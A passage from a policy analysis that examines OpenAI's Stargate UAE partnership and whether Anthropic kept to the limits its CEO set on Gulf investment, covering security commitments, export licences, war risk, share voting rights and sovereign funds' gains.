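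OpenAI published its security paper on 17 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced the campus. OpenAI promised hardware-backed protection, cryptographic safeguards and continuous monitoring, and said that nobody would gain access to its models or systems without its approval. It also said it would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some advanced models might be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". This last commitment is the most useful, since it would let OpenAI keep its most dangerous models out of Abu Dhabi while running weaker ones there. However, OpenAI would make the assessment itself, and the paper provides for no outside audit. A government that hosts a data centre can also get at it in ways an ordinary hacker can't, such as by putting pressure on local staff.

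The project also depends on American export licences, which OpenAI does not control. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. By the same rough figure of 2 kilowatts a chip, those chips would use about a third of the first 200 megawatts. When Reuters asked about the project in September 2026, G42 said work was going as planned and OpenAI spoke of "good progress", but neither company said how many chips had been installed.

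Diversion could mean smuggling chips to China, which is difficult because the server racks weigh more than a tonne and inspectors can count them. It could also mean renting chips in Abu Dhabi to Chinese users over the internet. OpenAI and Oracle should be able to prevent this in the cluster they operate, but they don't control the other four-fifths of the campus, where preventing diversion depends on the operators G42 chooses and on American enforcement.

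### "Democratic AI" in a monarchy

OpenAI presents its programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defines by three examples: people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, preventing governments from using AI "to amass control", and free competition. This definition does not require the partner country to hold elections or tolerate an opposition, so OpenAI can offer democratic AI to a hereditary monarchy without contradicting its wording. But "democratic" then means much less than most readers would assume.

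The second example would be a hard test to pass in the UAE, though, because the country has no independent court or free press to expose an abuse, which leaves OpenAI to do it. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI promises not to support mass domestic surveillance, including "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and retaliation against people for the "lawful exercise of rights". Those qualifications mean little where the rulers write the law, since a security service could describe the surveillance of a dissident as both authorised and lawful. OpenAI separately excludes gross violations of human rights, and a strict reading of that clause would rule out such surveillance. Under the principles, OpenAI should also not deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use", which is awkward for any partnership with an autocracy.

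The uses made public so far are mostly mundane. In the government project, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, which is not an independent source. Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments. ADNOC, the state oil company, signed a multi-year agreement to use OpenAI's platform for AI agents, as Stanciuc (2026) writes in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*. None of these uses is repressive, but the agreement that deserves most attention is a five-year contract with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. It makes part of Tahnoon's group a partner in distributing the models, and outsiders do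 not know how much OpenAI will see of how the final customers use them.

OpenAI's argument about access is strong in principle, since Emiratis and the country's many foreign workers can benefit from a good chatbot as much as anyone. But the company inflated some of its claims. It announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", though people there could already use ChatGPT. It also wrote that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. The area within that distance of Abu Dhabi includes most of India, Pakistan and the Middle East but excludes nearly all of China and South-East Asia. Rough population figures put its share of the world's population closer to a third than a half.

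Access can also come with censorship. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI set rules for local versions of ChatGPT, one of which it was testing in Estonia. A local version may change the language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts", and if the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. If OpenAI applied these rules in the UAE, a user who asked about political prisoners might get an incomplete answer and be told so. That is better than censorship the user doesn't know about, but it is hard to see how an answer could omit such a subject and keep the balance of facts.

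### Power, speed and Iranian missiles

The Gulf was also attractive because it seemed able to supply land and electricity faster than the United States. That advantage is real but limited. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Five gigawatts running all year would consume about 44 terawatt-hours, which the country would have to generate on top of what its homes and industry need. The first stage is not ahead of schedule either. A press release from mid-November 2026, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), still said the first 200 megawatts were due that year, as OpenAI had at the outset.

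The debate had hardly covered the risk that data centres in the Gulf could be attacked in a war. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

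State-backed companies kept working on the campus after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, people familiar with the project told the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the later stages, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Two sources expected the first phase to continue where it was, with extra protection.

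All of these sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how far the new plan had progressed or what it would cost. If the sources are right, the UAE will lose some of the savings in money and time that made it attractive. Dispersal also weakens security against theft, because each new site with a copy of a model's weights is another place to steal them from.

### Whether OpenAI has weighed the cost in public

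In its announcements, OpenAI presents its partnership with the UAE as good for everyone. Altman said in November 2026 that Abu Dhabi and the UAE were setting a "bold, global standard" in making sure AI's benefits reach everyone. OpenAI did not acknowledge there or in its May 2025 launch announcement, as Amodei did to his staff, that the arrangement would strengthen an autocratic government and that this was a reason against it.

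OpenAI's policy documents come closest to addressing partnerships like the one with the UAE in the national security principles that *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced that July, fourteen months after the Abu Dhabi launch. OpenAI concedes that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". In such cases, strategic alignment may count but "should not decide the question by itself", and OpenAI says it will also consider human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular deployment. This is a sensible approach, but OpenAI did not name the UAE or publish the result of applying the test to it. The principles also cover only national security and law enforcement, not permits or schools.

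Amodei wrote his frank memo for employees, and Anthropic's public reply to the leak was no franker than OpenAI's statements. No comparable message from inside OpenAI has leaked, but that doesn't show that nobody there raised the question. While drafting the principles, OpenAI held listening sessions across the company and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, for independent judgement. Staff so had at least one formal chance to object to partners like the UAE, though OpenAI has not published what they said.

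## Did Anthropic keep to the limits that the memo set?

Anthropic took money from a Gulf fund about six weeks after Amodei wrote to his staff, naming QIA as a significant investor in a $13 billion round in September 2025. In February 2026 MGX co-led a $30 billion round and QIA invested again (Anthropic, 2026). Both funds joined the $65 billion round in May. Anthropic listed only MGX among that round's significant investors, but QIA (2026) announced its own participation, its third in a row. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and MGX bought more of them in the offering, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026).

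| Date | Raised | Valuation | Gulf investors | What they put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA | Undisclosed |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA | MGX: hundreds of millions, according to unnamed sources; QIA: undisclosed |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA | Undisclosed |
| November 2026 (listing) | $119.5 billion | $1.5 trillion at the offer price | MGX | Undisclosed; reported paper gain on its whole stake of about $20 billion |

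Anthropic published the totals and valuations of the three private rounds. The figure for MGX's February investment comes from Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), whose sources described talks two days before the deal closed, so the final sum may have differed.

Press accounts tend to make the change of policy look more clear-cut than it was. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic ruled out the region's money and then backtracked, and Bloomberg called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source the company had previously ignored. Both overlook the shares that Mubadala bought from FTX in 2024, when Anthropic had reportedly ruled out only the Saudis. The 2024 purchase also matters for working out who gained from the memo.

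### How much richer Abu Dhabi became

An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, though this figure comes from the owner of the shares. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the price fell 8.5 per cent to $88.91 the next day. That would have taken at least $1.7 billion off the value of MGX's stake, but the gain was still enormous. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, two of Anthropic's best-known venture investors, each held about $25 billion of its shares at the offer price, so MGX was not far behind them.

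Amodei's admission that the money would benefit "dictators" was therefore correct. But most of this gain probably did not come from the policy he announced in the memo. Anthropic's valuations allow a rough check. The company's value grew by a factor of 2.4 between the February round, after which it was worth $380 billion, and the May round, before which it was worth $900 billion. It then grew by a factor of 1.4, from $965 billion after the May round to about $1.38 trillion before the new money from the listing, and the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day. Money invested in February therefore grew roughly fourfold, and money invested in May grew to about 1.7 times its original value.

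If MGX invested $900 million in February, the top of the reported range, it would have gained about $2.7 billion on that investment. To make the other $17 billion on the May round, it would have had to supply about $25 billion of the round's $65 billion, which is hard to believe because MGX neither led nor co-led the round. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from a stake that MGX owned before February 2026. Varghese confirms that MGX had an earlier stake, but not where it came from.

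The FTX shares are the most obvious source of the gain, since Mubadala, which bought them, is one of MGX's founders. A stake worth a little over $20 billion was about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic at the close of the first day's trading, counting all shares and options. Mubadala bought a little under 3 per cent in 2024, so even if later share issues diluted its stake by more than half, it could still explain the whole gain. If this inference is right, most of Abu Dhabi's profit came from a sale that paid FTX's creditors, not Anthropic. Anthropic consented to that sale, so it isn't blameless, but the change of course in the memo would account for only the smaller part of the profit.

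Qatar's gain is unknown because QIA has not disclosed its stake. By the same method, $1 billion invested in September 2025 would have been worth up to $7.6 billion at the first day's close. The profit of up to $6.6 billion would be several times what a cautious investor would have expected in July 2025, but only 1.2 per cent of the $557 billion that, according to Maceda, QIA managed at the time. The rulers also had good alternatives, because if Anthropic had turned MGX away, MGX could have put more into OpenAI and xAI, in which it also owns shares and whose value was also rising fast.

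### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Anthropic raised $108 billion in the three private rounds, slightly more than the $100 billion that Amodei had hoped to raise in the Gulf alone. The Gulf probably supplied little of it. QIA and MGX took part five times between them, and even if they had put in $1 billion each time, they would have supplied less than 5 per cent of the total.

Anthropic then spent very little of what it raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's listing documents, puts the total raised before the listing at $141 billion, of which $131 billion was still on hand. Anthropic could have repaid all the Gulf money with little effect on its finances. The cash still served a purpose, because Anthropic had committed to about $800 billion of compute, and suppliers signing contracts that large want evidence that a customer can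 pay.

Amodei knew none of this in July 2025, and "substantially harder" was a reasonable forecast at the time. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then below $5 billion, and he could not have counted on it passing $47 billion within a year. The company was also taking real risks. One investor told Semafor in 2026 that it was performing "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

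It became less reasonable quite soon. Three American investors led the September round, and QIA was one of 22 that Anthropic named. Another was GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, which later led the February round jointly with the American firm Coatue. Anthropic could therefore get patient state money outside the Gulf. When it went back to MGX and QIA in 2026, it had much better evidence than in July 2025 that it could do without them.

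Refusing the Gulf funds would still have meant a worse price for Anthropic, because more bidders push the price up. Suppose that refusing them had lowered its valuation before the September round by 5 per cent. To raise the same $13 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell 7.4 per cent of the company instead of 7.1 per cent. Existing shareholders would have disliked that, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from competing at the frontier. By the time of the listing, there were plenty of buyers. Hedge funds that had missed the offering paid $111.50 a share when trading opened, against an offer price of $83.

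### Who votes

The memo's main safeguard was that investors would get no leverage. Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of share and can be used to check whether investors have had formal leverage since the listing.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
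| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most of the board, so a Gulf fund could not take control of the company by buying shares. It also could not win an ordinary shareholder vote against the founders. Even if every other shareholder sided with MGX, they would lose by 49.9 per cent to 50.1. MGX itself, with about 1.2 per cent of the shares, would have at most around 1 per cent of the votes. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is a real weakness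 for anyone relying on the trust to restrain the founders, but it does not give Abu Dhabi any control.

The arrangement is looser than the memo's "purely financial investment" in one small respect, because the Class A shares that MGX bought in the offering carry votes. Anthropic also had a non-voting class, which it used for the $26 billion of shares that it sold to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, alongside the listing (Anthropic, 2026). MGX has too few votes to decide anything, so they give it hardly any leverage. But the fund, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, has more formal rights per share than Anthropic's American chip suppliers received.

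The founders' share also dates only from the listing. When it announced the private rounds, Anthropic did not say what rights the investors received, and the prospectus doesn't show whether MGX or QIA had special access to information between September 2025 and November 2026.

However, Amodei was less worried about votes than about soft power, which he had predicted and which no class of share removes. The listing has weakened that power, since Anthropic received almost $118 billion from the offering and the private sale and can now raise more from public investors. But Anthropic also has $800 billion of compute commitments and will probably need large investors again to meet them. MGX, which co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round according to Varghese, can easily invest in a competitor instead.

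Amazon has far more of this kind of influence. Fortune (2026) reports estimates of a percentage stake in the mid-to-high teens, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. A dispute with Amazon would make it hard for Anthropic to run its models, whereas a dispute with MGX would lose it a bidder. The Gulf's leverage is smaller by comparison, although the UAE, unlike Amazon, has a security service and jails its critics.

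### Where Claude runs

Amodei objected most firmly to building large data centres in the Gulf, and Anthropic seems to have kept to that limit. In its May 2026 funding announcement, it listed up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2 in the Memphis area. In November 2025, it had announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York. It has announced no project like Stargate UAE, and the money from MGX and QIA did not come with a published promise to build one.

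Anthropic took Gulf money and, as far as its announcements show, built its data centres outside the Gulf. This is the strongest evidence in its favour, because Amodei had feared that investors would want concessions. Anthropic may have avoided making them because it took fairly little money.

Despite the geographic separation, Anthropic has an indirect financial link to Abu Dhabi. MGX has also invested in SpaceX, and its directors noted in October 2026 that SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity was growing faster. Anthropic is one of the customers leasing that capacity, so a little of its spending on American compute goes back to Abu Dhabi. The emirate gets some profit but no physical control over the machines, an arrangement Amodei had said he could accept.

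It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's cloud partners run Claude in the Gulf. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Amazon runs data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. A customer in Dubai can use Claude through a local cloud account while the model runs in another country. But a cloud provider could also load Claude's weights onto machines in the Gulf, where they would be exposed to theft or seizure much as OpenAI's are in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic's announcements support the claim that it has no large data centre of its own in the region, but they don't list where its partners run Claude, so they don't show that no copy of the model is there. The memo's limit covered only Anthropic's own large data centres, but anyone who criticises OpenAI over stolen weights should also want Anthropic to account for any copies of Claude that its partners keep in the Gulf.

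### G42 and MGX as customers

In June 2026 The Intercept reported signs that G42 and MGX were using Claude. Its evidence was DNS data, the public records for internet domains. Companies can use these records to prove to a software supplier that they own a domain, so that their employees can log in. According to The Intercept, both firms had configured their systems to give staff access to Anthropic's tools.

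DNS records like these are good evidence that someone set up access to Claude, because outsiders can't normally change a company's DNS records. They do not show how many people use Claude or what they use it for. Staff at MGX and G42 may be using it for routine work, such as summarising annual reports or fixing a payroll system. The Intercept did not report that either company had used Claude for surveillance.

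Selling to them would not break the memo's rules either, since Amodei had approved of selling AI services in the region if Anthropic enforced its usage policy. But the conflict of interest is no longer hypothetical, because Sheikh Tahnoon now chairs both an apparent customer and a large shareholder. Outsiders would learn that G42 had misused Claude only if G42 or Anthropic disclosed it, so the lack of a known violation is little evidence of how well the policy works.

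### What Anthropic says about autocracies in public

Amodei has kept to the memo's view of hardware in his public writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he counted non-democratic countries with large data centres among the possible abusers of powerful AI. He worried less about them than about China, since they do not develop frontier models, but he warned that their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI for their own ends. He had made the same argument to his staff against Gulf data centres.

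In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper on who will lead in AI by 2028. "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment," it wrote, and it described China's use of AI for censorship, hacking and the repression of minorities. The Intercept, which quoted these passages, objected that Anthropic had not mentioned its part-owner in Abu Dhabi. It accused the company of a double standard and said it was as "calculating and ethically flexible" as its competitors. Anthropic declined to comment.

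The omission is fair to criticize. MGX and QIA both invested in the month the paper came out, and readers of a paper about authoritarian AI would want to know that an authoritarian government owned part of the company that wrote it. The Intercept exaggerates a bit in saying that Anthropic seldom acknowledges this, because Anthropic named MGX in two funding announcements. But it was too generous in reasoning that the UAE's stake was probably small because MGX had bought in late. The $20 billion gain that MGX reported five months later suggests an earlier and much larger holding.

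Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE, like China, is "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He generally agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China. But he thinks the company's talk of democracy serves to keep regulation light by persuading Washington that the AI companies' success is a matter of national security. He also thinks the Emirati stake makes Anthropic's arguments look like "a cynical policy position".

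Tokson's comparison is sound on how the two governments treat their citizens. It is weaker on the danger they pose to other countries, which is most of what Anthropic's paper is about. China has its own frontier developers and a large military, while the UAE depends on American chips that Washington can withhold, so a company can consistently fear China more. His explanation of the motive also fits only part of the record. Anthropic had asked for stricter rules on chip exports and more money to enforce them, a request that an opponent of regulation would be unlikely to make, though those rules fall mainly on Nvidia and Chinese rivals.

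The paper's omission of the Gulf could also be an early sign of the soft power that Amodei expected. The evidence for that is thin, because Anthropic's April 2025 submission on chip exports, made before it had raised any money in the Gulf, did not single out the region either. A better test would be a dispute in which MGX wants something that conflicts with Anthropic's stated policy, such as an American decision on whether to license several hundred thousand more chips for Abu Dhabi. Anthropic would probably have argued for strict conditions in 2025, but doing so now would go against the interests of a shareholder.
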